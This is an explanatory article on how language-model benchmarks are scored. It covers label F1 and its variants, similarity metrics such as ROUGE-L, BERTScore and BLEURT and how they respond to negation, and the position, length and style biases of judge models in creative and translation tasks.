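
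### When no label applies

A review that says only "We stayed in June" mentions none of the six topics. If the model correctly answers "none", F1 and Jaccard both become 0/0. The usual fix is to score a correct "none" as 1 and any other answer to that item as 0.

That rule is fair for a single item but can distort an average. In TADDLE, experts found no defects in 68.9% of the peer reviews, so a program that always answered "none" would have an average Jaccard of 0.689. BERT, an older language model, had the same Jaccard and a micro F1 of 0.093. DeepSeek V3.2 had a slightly higher Jaccard, 0.715, but a micro F1 of 0.396.

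Micro F1 has the opposite weakness. A correct "none" adds nothing to any of its counts, so it does not raise the score, although adding a label to an empty item (one where no label applies) lowers it. It is clearer to report the share of empty items that the model leaves empty separately from F1 on the rest.

Macro F1 has a similar problem when a label never appears in the reference answers and the model never gives it, because that label's F1 is undefined. Opitz and Burst set it to 0, which lowers the average although the model made no mistake. Leaving labels that never occur in the reference answers out of the macro average avoids this, but the micro score should still count any false uses of them.

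### When one kind of mistake is worse

F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a single F1 score can't show which of them is low. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a labeling task in which every label had an F1 between about 0.67 and 0.75, so none stood out as the problem. Comparing precision with recall pointed to a catch-all label called "descriptive". After the researchers rewrote the labeling rules, macro F1 on new texts rose from 0.651 to 0.679, although F1 for "descriptive" fell slightly.

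If a designer knows which mistake is worse but not by how much, F-beta is a simple adjustment:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β of 2 puts more weight on recall and a β of 0.5 puts more on precision.

| Answer | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleanliness, staff | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| all six topics | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

F2 gives a higher score to the answer that lists everything, which would suit a hotel that checks every flagged topic by hand and mainly worries about missing one. It also rewards over-listing even more, so it becomes more important to publish the score for listing everything.

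As with single labels, a cost-weighted score is better when the designer can estimate the costs. Suppose a missed topic costs the hotel $20 and a false one costs $2. Then answering "cleanliness, staff", which misses one topic, costs $20, while listing all six topics, three of them false, costs $6. Each mistake has a fixed cost, whereas the F1 penalty for a mistake depends on the other labels. One extra label lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 if the review has one topic, but only to 0.91 if it has five. Costs can also differ by label, so missing a complaint about a gas leak can count for more than missing a remark about breakfast.

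*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) opens with a factory manager who must choose between two programs that sort components into long-lasting and short-lived. Most common metrics favor program B, which is right 75% of the time, against 62% for program A. When the manager asks how to know that these metrics are appropriate, the developers reply that they are widely used. But B mislabels short-lived components as long-lasting slightly more often than A does (18% of all components, against 15%). At these rates, A is the better choice if that mistake costs more than about five times as much as the opposite one.

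### The F1 that counts words

In question answering, "F1" usually measures overlap between words rather than labels. The program treats the response and the reference answer as bags of words and applies the same formula to the words they share. Durmazkeser and colleagues list F1 alongside text-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU.

The two versions give the same result if every label is a single word, but they differ when labels have several words, because the word version, like ROUGE-L, gives credit to a wrong label for any words it shares with the right one.

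Like any metric that counts shared words, word-overlap F1 can penalize correct free-form answers that are worded differently from the reference and reward wrong ones that share its words. Long answers also lose points, because each extra word that isn't in the reference lowers precision. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that both exact match and word-overlap F1 miss many correct answers from language models.

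A program can count passages as well as words and labels. *HalluPeer* (2026) asks models to mark the false passages in peer reviews. Qwen3-32B has an F1 of 0.41 when the program counts words, 0.25 when it counts passages that match exactly, and 0.44 when it accepts any overlapping passage. A paper that reports F1 should therefore name the unit as well as the average.

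## How well does similarity to a reference answer measure correctness?

Word-overlap F1 is a poor fit for semantic-match tasks, such as restating the hotel review. Similarity metrics compare the answer with the reference in more refined ways. They all rest on the assumption that an answer close to the reference is probably correct, but they measure closeness differently.

Suppose the reference answer is "The room and staff were good but the wifi failed every night". The table shows how ROUGE-L, the oldest of four common similarity metrics, scores three answers.

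| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The room and staff were good but the wifi worked every night | No | 0.92 |
| Every night the wifi failed but the room and staff were good | Yes | 0.50 |
| Clean place, kind people, no working internet | Yes | 0 |

### ROUGE-L

The ROUGE family of metrics dates from 2004, when researchers needed a cheap way to grade summaries. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed:

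precision = LCS / words in the answer

recall = LCS / words in the reference answer

ROUGE-L is the F1 of these two numbers.

ROUGE-L gives its highest score to the only wrong answer, the one with "worked". That answer matches 11 of the 12 words in order, so its precision, recall and ROUGE-L are all 11/12 = 0.92. The answer that starts with "Every night" has the same 12 words as the reference, but the longest series in the same order is 6 words, "the room and staff were good", so it scores 0.50. The last answer shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

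Researchers have known about these weaknesses since at least 2019, when *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues) described them in both ROUGE and BLEU, a similar metric for translation. Several researchers extended ROUGE with synonym dictionaries or word vectors, but Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) noted in *Neural Text Summarization* that none of these versions was widely adopted.

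### BERTScore

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms. It uses a language model such as BERT to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in context. *BERTScore* (2019) presents it as a simple metric for any task that has reference texts.

The calculation starts with the cosine similarity s(i, j) between each token i of the answer and each token j of the reference. Each token then keeps only its best match. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) sets out the formulas for an answer with m tokens and a reference with n:

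precision = (1/m) × Σ over i of [ the largest s(i, j) for any j ]

recall = (1/n) × Σ over j of [ the largest s(i, j) for any i ]

F1 then combines the two in the usual way.

Take the reference "wifi failed" and the answer "internet never worked", with these invented similarities:

| | wifi | failed |
|---|---|---|
| internet | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| never | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| worked | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Precision is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.67, recall is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.71. That is a reasonable score for a correct answer that would get 0 from ROUGE-L. But if the model leaves out "never" and answers "internet worked", precision and F1 both rise to 0.75, even though the answer now means the opposite. Real vectors would give different numbers, because "never" would also change the vector for "worked", but the underlying problem remains. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors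 because people use them in the same kinds of sentences.

### BLEURT

BLEURT is an encoder that reads the answer and the reference together and predicts how a person would rate the answer. The encoder turns the pair of texts into one vector v, and the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in it:

BLEURT = w · v + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training, which *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes in three steps. The developers start with an ordinary BERT model. They then train it on Wikipedia sentences paired with altered copies, which they make by dropping words, having BERT fill in blanks, or translating a sentence into another language and back. *MISMATCH* (2023) reports 1.8 million of these pairs. For each pair, the model learns to predict several things, including the BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one sentence follows logically from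 the other. Finally, the developers train the model on human ratings for a particular task.

An encoder trained on human ratings can learn that changing "failed" to "worked" matters more than changing "good" to "nice". But BLEURT's middle training step also trains it to imitate metrics that score the two changes almost the same. *BLEURT* (2020) reports the best results of its time on three years of translation data and on a data-to-text task. The original version was for English, so scoring Chinese or Greek requires a later multilingual version.

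### Cosine between sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a single vector, called an embedding. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cosine = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Developers built them largely for searching and grouping texts, where two complaints about hotel wifi should be close together. Grouping by subject is less useful for checking answers, because "the wifi failed" and "the wifi worked" are about the same subject. One vector represents the whole text, so a single crucial word may hardly change it.

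### What happens when the meaning is reversed?

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) gives an example in which BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, scored a sentence at 0.67 against its negation. One example doesn't show how common the problem is, but a larger test gives similar evidence. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) took machine translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, damaged the human reference translations in controlled ways, and measured how far each metric's score fell. BERTScore F1 stays the same if the answer and the reference are swapped, so its results also show what would happen if the answer were damaged instead.

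| Damage | Average fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Typos in about 30% of the text | 0.068 |
| A neighboring sentence instead of the right one | 0.066 |
| The same sentence in another language | 0.060 |
| A neighboring sentence added at the end | 0.023 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.011 |

BERTScore does respond to negation, moving in the wrong direction in only 5% of cases. But reversing an answer's meaning lowers its score only a sixth as much as typos that leave the meaning intact. A harmless difference in wording could easily outweigh the effect of a reversed meaning.

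Even replacing the sentence with a different one lowered the score by only 0.066, so nearly all the differences that matter fall within a narrow band. In xCOMET and MetricX, two metrics trained on human ratings of translations, negation also lowered scores by only about a sixth as much as a different sentence did. The typos lowered their scores far more than negation did. Both metrics also use the original English, so a weak response to a false reference could be a strength, but they should then have ignored the typos too.

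Kim and colleagues put more emphasis on another finding, that metrics give higher scores when the reference has the wrong names. This is hard to believe. When they swapped names in the reference, chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. It rose most, by 49 points, when they changed the fewest names. Changing a name can't make a reference that much more similar to an independent translation. It looks more like the program mistakenly compared an altered text with its own original, so the result is poor evidence about how wrong names affect scores.

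Training can reduce the problem with negation. *This is not correct!* introduces NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT trained on negated sentences. Kané and colleagues tested whether metrics could rank sentences by whether they contradicted a given sentence, were unrelated to it or followed from it. An encoder trained on human similarity ratings had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the right order, while ROUGE reached at most 0.53. Before using a trained metric, a designer can test it on a few dozen reference answers whose meaning has been reversed.

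### The Greek examinations

In a real benchmark, most wrong answers don't simply reverse the reference answer, so a metric might still rank models correctly. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) provides a test of this. They gave four models questions from two sets of Greek examinations: Prot-Ex, for entry to selective state schools, and Pan-Ex, for entry to university. They scored the open-ended answers with BERTScore and with a judge model, Gemma 3 27B, which compared each answer with the official solution and gave it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

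The four models' average BERTScores ranged only from 64% to 71% across the two benchmarks, while their average judge scores ranged from 31% to 84%. The table shows the results for Pan-Ex, along with the models' accuracy on its multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

| Model | BERTScore, open questions | Judge score, open questions | Accuracy, closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9% | 75.5% | 66.1% |
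| Gemma-4-26B | 66.9% | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| KriKri-8B | 64.8% | 59.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 30.8% | 49.5% |

BERTScore ranks Llama second and Qwen last, while the judge ranks Qwen first and Llama last. The study has no human grades to check either ranking against, and the judge belongs to the same family as one of the models. But the judge's ranking is much more plausible, because accuracy on the closed questions, which doesn't depend on a judge, also puts Llama last, well behind Qwen.

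Scores in a narrow range can still rank models well. On Prot-Ex, average BERTScores ran only from 67.1% to 71.3%, yet they put the four models in the same order as the judge. But when the real differences are this small on the metric's scale, a difference in style can reverse them. On Pan-Ex, Qwen's BERTScore fell behind mostly in Latin, Ancient Greek and biology. In Latin, Qwen had the lowest BERTScore of the four models, 53.3%, and the highest judge score, 66.1%.

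One mathematics problem shows how a wrong answer can get a typical BERTScore. Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. Orpheus gives Hypatia some, which doubles Hypatia's number and leaves Orpheus with three more than Hypatia. The question is how many each had at first, and the right answer is 21 and 6. Llama answered 15 and 12, which is what they have afterwards. The judge gave this answer 0, but its BERTScore was 0.70, partly because the official solution also mentions 15 and 12 as an intermediate step.

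That 0.70 was above Llama's average BERTScore in the subject (0.66) and just below Qwen's (0.71), although Qwen's average judge score was 89%. Reading 0.70 as "70% correct" would be badly misleading.

The judge made mistakes too. According to its explanation for the candy problem, 15 and 12 met none of the conditions, but they add up to 27 and differ by three. In an Ancient Greek question, Gemma-4-26B misidentified the word a pronoun referred to, but the judge gave it 0.25 because the answer showed some understanding of the passage. Kyriazi and colleagues describe this as credit for mere effort. It is a fault, but a much smaller one than giving wrong and right answers nearly the same score.

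### Length and added explanations

The longer an answer is, the less a single error affects its score. One reversed word lowers ROUGE-L by 0.08 in a 12-word restatement but by only 0.01 in a 100-word one, even if both make the same false statement about the wifi.

Unrequested explanations lower the ROUGE-L score of a correct answer. If a model gives the reference answer word for word and adds 12 words of comment, recall is still 1 but precision falls to 0.5, and ROUGE-L is 0.67, compared with 0.92 for the false answer with "worked". BERTScore is less affected by added text. In Kim and colleagues' test, an added sentence lowered it by only 0.023. Such a small drop is useful if the extra sentence is harmless, but not if the model made it up.

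A designer can reduce these effects by stating a length in the instruction and scoring only the part of the response that contains the answer. Reporting only recall would remove the penalty for explanations, but it would reward a model for writing as much as possible.

### Language

A metric that works in English can fail in another language for trivial reasons. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, found that ROUGE's default program for splitting text into words discards Cyrillic letters, which made its scores for Ukrainian nearly useless. In their tests, chrF was reliable across languages and often matched trained metrics. Designers working in Chinese, Greek or Hindi can check whether ROUGE has the same fault by scoring a few reference answers against themselves.

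With a multilingual encoder, BERTScore may take only about 0.06 off the score of an answer entirely in the wrong language, because the encoder gives similar vectors to words with the same meaning in different languages. The *BERTScore* paper reports less stable results for languages with little training text. It also reports that no encoder was clearly best, and scores from different encoders aren't comparable, so a benchmark should name the encoder it used.

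### How many references does a task need?

A single reference answer is only one of many good ones. Kryściński and colleagues asked people to summarize 100 news articles, averaging 16.6 sentences each, and mark the sentences they had relied on. On average, three or more people marked the same sentence only 0.6 times per article. This rose to 1.4 when the summary had to answer three given questions. A precise instruction therefore makes a single reference fairer, though people still disagreed a good deal.

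The other remedy is to store several references and use the best match, as Super-NaturalInstructions does. Suppose the designer adds "Clean hotel, kind staff, no working internet" to the hotel item. The answer "Clean place, kind people, no working internet" now shares five of seven words with a reference, so its ROUGE-L rises from 0 to 0.71. But "Clean hotel, kind staff, working internet", which is wrong about the internet, gets 0.92. Extra references help paraphrases that are correct, but they don't stop answers that reverse the meaning from scoring well. They also tend to raise every model's score, so results from benchmarks with one reference per item aren't comparable with results from those with five.

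References can also be worse than the answers being scored, and a similarity metric then penalizes an answer for improving on the reference. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has experts mark errors in human reference translations as well as in machine ones. Kim and colleagues found that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three in 2024. Depending on the year and the languages, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments had at least one marked error.

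### The record in machine translation

Similarity metrics work best for translation, because the source text fixes the meaning, professional references exist, and WMT has collected human ratings for many years. Developers have used those ratings to train metrics such as COMET22, which reads the source, the translation and the reference. Eigler and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained metrics correlated above 0.9 with human ratings for widely used languages. The correlation was about 0.4 for overlap metrics on summaries.

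Trained metrics did less well in the two latest WMT comparisons. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of metrics and judge models on 14 language pairs with references. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results from the 2026 round for eight language pairs. In the table, "Systems" shows how well a metric's scores matched human judgments about which translation system was better, and "Segments" how well they matched human judgments about individual passages. The segment measures differ between the years, so only figures within a column are comparable.

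| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Judge model (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

In 2025, judge models were better than chrF and BERTScore at comparing systems but worse at scoring individual passages. This surprised Lavie and colleagues, who suggest that harder, longer texts and a wider range of languages may have contributed. The lead chrF and BERTScore had on passages is less impressive than it looks, because a metric deliberately given only the translation, without the source or the reference, scored 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1.

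By 2026, the best judge models were ahead on both measures without using a reference. However, chrF was only 0.034 behind on systems, even though it works by counting characters. The choice of judge also matters, since one based on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored below chrF on both measures, with 0.884 on systems and 0.510 on segments.

COMET22 did poorly in 2025 partly because developers had used similar metrics to improve their translation systems. When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the results for a selection of systems to allow for this, COMET22's score for comparing systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. A system can learn to score higher on a trained metric without translating any better, so a developer shouldn't use the same metric both to tune a model and to report its quality.

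### Cost and repeatability

Similarity metrics also cost very little to run. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, designed a judge for translations to cost as little as possible, using GPT-5.4 without reasoning and grading up to 20 segments at a time. But scoring the 2026 WMT test data took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. An ordinary computer can run chrF on the same data without a model.

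A fixed version of chrF or BERTScore also gives the same text the same score every time. The Tencent Hunyuan Team had its judge grade each of 651 translations ten times, and the scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points out of 100. This is small compared with the 15.6 points between ten human annotators, and averaging over many items reduces it further. But exact repeatability makes it easier to tell whether a small change in a benchmark result comes from the model.

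### When is a similarity metric still a sound choice?

A similarity metric can work well for comparing models' average scores over many items if the reference answer fixes most of the content. The instruction should say what to include and roughly how long the answer should be. The models also need to write in a similar style, or the metric may give a higher score to the model whose style happens to match the references.

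The designer also needs evidence that the metric agrees with people on the same kind of task, in the same language, and for models about as good as the ones under test. A strong record in translation isn't enough to justify using a metric on exam answers. The designer also needs separate checks for errors the metric is likely to miss, such as the wrong language, a changed number or a missing "not".

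A similarity metric is a poor basis for passing or failing a single answer. When researchers used BLEURT this way with an untested cut-off, it rejected almost every answer. A hotel chain could sensibly use chrF or BERTScore every night to check whether the latest version of its model restates 5,000 reviews as well as the previous one did. But it shouldn't use either to decide whether a particular restatement is accurate enough to send to the manager, who needs to know whether the wifi failed or worked.

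## What does a judge model's score measure in creative tasks?

The playful hotel reply has no reference answer, so a similarity metric has nothing to compare it with. Benchmark designers usually have a judge model score responses to such tasks. The meaning of the score depends on the instructions they give the judge.

### Four ways to ask for a judgment

In the simplest design, the judge sees the instruction and one reply and gives a grade, such as a number from 1 to 10. CIF-Bench scores its creative tasks this way. In another design, the judge sees two replies and picks the better one. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models agree with people more closely when they compare two answers than when they grade one at a time. This is plausible, since a judge can pick the funnier of two jokes without deciding whether it deserves a 7 or an 8.

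A judge can also grade a reply against a reference answer. That suits exam questions, but in a creative task the reference is only one example of good work, and the judge may mark down a better reply for differing from it.

Finally, a designer can give the judge criteria written for each prompt. Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, collected 1,239 writing tasks, from continuing a novel to drafting a tender. For each task, a language model writes five criteria and describes what earns a high or low grade on each. The judge grades the response from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the score is the average. Criteria for the hotel reply might include "makes a joke about the wifi" and "doesn't mock the guest". Kim and colleagues use a version in which some criteria count more than others:

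score = Σ over criteria k of [ weight of k × grade on k ]

The weights add up to 1.

### Grades between the whole numbers

On a short scale, many replies get the same grade. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text, makes finer distinctions by using the probability that the judge gives to each possible grade:

weighted grade = Σ over grades g of [ g × probability of g ]

Suppose a judge grades two hotel replies from 1 to 5.

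| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Likeliest grade | Weighted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second reply | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

Both replies would normally get a 4, but the weighted grades put the first one ahead. If the judge's provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the evaluator can ask for the grade 20 times and average the answers. Neither method helps when the judge assigns nearly all the probability to one grade. The decimals also show only which reply the judge scores higher, and hotel guests may prefer the other one.

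### From choices to win rates

A benchmark designer can turn a judge's choices between pairs of replies into a win rate, usually by counting a tie as half a win. A model with 55 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 60%. The win rate depends on the opponent, so a model that writes badly can still win 90% of its comparisons with a much worse model.

Leaderboards with many models convert the choices into ratings. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, set out two common systems. The Bradley-Terry model gives each model a strength β and fits all the strengths at once:

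probability that A beats B = β(A) / (β(A) + β(B))

If A beats B 60% of the time, A is 1.5 times as strong. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should beat it 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

The Elo system, which comes from chess, updates the ratings R after every comparison:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

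The actual result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With K set to 32, as in Gârbacea and colleagues' study, a model rated 1100 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1000. A win raises its rating by 11.5 points, and a loss lowers it by 20.5.

Both systems assume that a single number can describe each model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this assumption on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. It linked departures from the assumption to how similar the answers are.

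### One grade for three qualities

Suppose the hotel's instruction is "Write a playful reply to this guest and ask them to email the manager." Two models respond:

Reply A: "Our wifi overheard you praising the staff and sulked all night. We have spoken to it firmly. It promises to behave on your next visit."

Reply B: "We're sorry our wifi slept better than you did. Please email our manager, who is awake and would like to make it up to you."

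A judge might grade them like this:

| | Creativity | Fluency | Following the instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Reply B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Reply A is more charming than reply B but never mentions the manager. If the hotel needs unhappy guests to get in touch, only B is usable, yet the two replies have the same average grade. Doubling the weight on following the instruction lowers A's average to 6 and leaves B's at 7. But a dull reply with grades of 5, 5 and 7 would also get a 6, so the average still wouldn't show what was wrong with A.

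Asking the judge to choose between the two replies is no more informative, because it has to weigh a good joke against an unmet request and the designer sees only which reply won. Asking for the judge's reasons may not explain the choice either. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) studied models that explained their reasoning as they rated literary and informal texts, and found that the stated reasons did not always match the scores.

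The best solution is to publish the three grades separately and to score the request to email the manager as a yes-or-no question. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, publishes the parts of its score alongside the total. Wu and colleagues also report some criteria separately. On prompts that specified a format, GPT-4o averaged 8.2 over all the criteria but 8.9 on those about format, so it scored lower on the other criteria.

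### The order of the replies

The order of two replies can affect which one a judge model chooses. Earlier studies found that swapping the replies changed the verdict in 25% to 50% of cases. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, using pairs of chatbot answers that experts had compared. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. If a benchmark always put a new model in the position that Qwen3 8B favors, the model would appear to win about 69% of the time against an equally good rival.

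Repeating the test in the same order would not expose this, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Qwen3 8B had a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, swapping the order changed Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs. On 794 of those pairs, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and on only one did it choose whichever came first.

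*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason for such differences. Four judges chose between pairs of news article summaries, and swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs. The judges usually favored the summary next to the article in the prompt. When the researchers moved the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning, three of the four judges switched from favoring the second summary to the first. A bias measured with one prompt layout may therefore not apply to another.

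The standard remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and either average the verdicts or count a win only if the same reply wins twice. This cancels the advantage of position, but a judge that gives different verdicts in the two orders for half the pairs still provides little information about those pairs. Zarei and colleagues let the judge call two summaries equal and had it assess each criterion before deciding, which together cut the share of pairs with order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. A designer who allows ties should also report how often the judge picked a winner, since a judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent.

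Judging every pair in both orders takes roughly twice as many judge calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, suggests first swapping the order of a few closely matched pairs to see whether it matters. This is a sensible check, but a designer who finds a bias will still need to swap the rest.

### Length

Early judge models often chose longer answers. Norman and colleagues conclude that this bias is now small, because the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. These figures are surprisingly low, since chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 in a sample of this size.

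Zarei and colleagues found a much stronger effect on summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer on average. When they held each summary to about a tenth of the article's length, the slightly longer one won only 57%.

Judge models' preference for longer texts may be partly justified, because a longer summary can contain more of the important facts. People often choose longer texts too. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories from a Reddit writing forum, and the longer story was more popular in 65% of pairs before the lengths were balanced.

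AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a fixed rival, uses length-controlled win rates. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the rival's. A simplified version is:

log-odds of winning = a + b × (difference in length)

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.016 per word. A model whose replies are 40 words longer than its rival's has log-odds of 0.2 + 0.016 × 40 = 0.84, or a win rate of 70%. Setting the length difference to zero lowers the log-odds to 0.2 and the win rate to 55%.

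55% is the fairer figure if the extra 40 words are padding, but if they contain a second good joke, the correction takes away credit that the model earned. A designer can avoid the problem by stating a length in the instruction, but models often miss it. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts came within 10% of the target length 60% of the time, and GLM-4.5-Air's did so only 7% of the time, so the researchers had the models revise their summaries up to 100 times. That is a good way to study judges, but a test of instruction following should score the first draft, because keeping to the length is part of the task.

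### AI-written prose and bunched grades

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares how a judge model and human readers graded 100 stories by people and 100 by AI. Five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each. Neither the readers nor the judge knew where a story came from. The table shows average grades out of 5 for four of the eleven qualities they graded.

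| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |

Readers saw little difference between the two groups on most of the eleven qualities, but the judge graded the AI stories higher on all of them. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference. A general preference for AI prose fits the results better, since stories from all five companies' models got perfect grades for creativity. Zarei and colleagues tested for self-preference more directly by having GPT-OSS-120b judge its own summaries, and found no sign that it favored them more than the other judges did.

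The perfect grades also left the judge unable to rank the five models on creativity, since every AI story got 5.00. Grades bunch less in WritingBench, where 14 of the 16 models scored between 7.0 and 8.6 out of 10. Even there, changing the judge can affect the score more than changing the model. *Writer-R1* (2026) rescored WritingBench responses with several judges and reports that one model scored 0.614 with one judge and 0.538 with another. Asking the judge to choose between two replies helps with bunching because it can't give both the top grade. Probability-weighted grades may also help if the judge isn't certain which grade to give.

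Evaluators usually reduce the effect of one judge model's biases by averaging scores from a panel of judges from different developers. If three judges make independent errors of about the same size, averaging shrinks the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it shrinks by only 18%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all three judges share.

For the same reason, agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) used agreement between judges to validate its grades because human experts were scarce and costly. Its four judges agreed 88.9% of the time about which of two translation systems was better, but this may reflect a shared preference for one style rather than the quality of the translations.

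### How often do judges agree with people?

The broadest early comparison is JUDGE-BENCH, from *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024). It tested 11 models on 20 datasets that people had already judged. GPT-4o's agreement with people averaged a kappa of 0.28 where they had chosen between categories and a rank correlation of 0.50 where they had given grades. Agreement varied widely by dataset, with a kappa of 0.84 on one set of instruction-following comparisons but −0.24 on a dataset about the safety of conversations.

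These models are out of date, but two results are relevant to the hotel reply. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58 on instruction-following pairs designed to mislead the judge, and a smaller model, Mixtral 8x7B, dropped from 0.54 to 0.06. All the models agreed poorly with people about how engaging a text was. A merged grade therefore combines a fairly reliable judgment of whether a reply follows the instruction with a much less reliable one of whether it is charming. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that the judges agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a drawback when benchmarking language models.

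Tests from 2025 and 2026 deal with writing more directly. Wu and colleagues had five trained annotators compare pairs of responses to 300 WritingBench prompts. Fein and colleagues tested whether judges could pick the more popular of two Reddit stories. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Ying, Li and colleagues used 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with obvious errors and aimed to match each pair for length, so that the pairs differed mostly in creativity, style and emotional effect. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Dong and colleagues gave some of these pairs to newer judges.

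| Test | What the judge compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Responses to many kinds of writing prompt | 79% for GPT-4o, 87% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit stories | 58% to 73% |
| Ying and colleagues | AI texts without obvious errors | 54% on average, 69% at best |
| Chen and colleagues | A sample of the same AI texts | 51% to 64% |

When a judge chooses between two equally common verdicts, 87% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.74, 73% to 0.46 and 54% to 0.08. The most likely reason for the spread is that ordinary responses differ in ways that are easy to spot, such as a missing section or the wrong format. Once researchers remove these faults, the judge has to recognize good style, and most judges do barely better than chance. The studies also used different judges and prompts, so this explanation isn't certain.

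Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 52.7% of Chen and colleagues' creative pairs, or 57.2% when given written criteria. On a set of research reports, criteria raised its agreement from 47.3% to 71.0%. Criteria help most when they specify what to look for, which is easier to write down for a research report than for a joke. In WritingBench, criteria written for each prompt worked best, with Claude's agreement at 87%, compared with 65% for one fixed set for all prompts and 59% for a set for each subject area.

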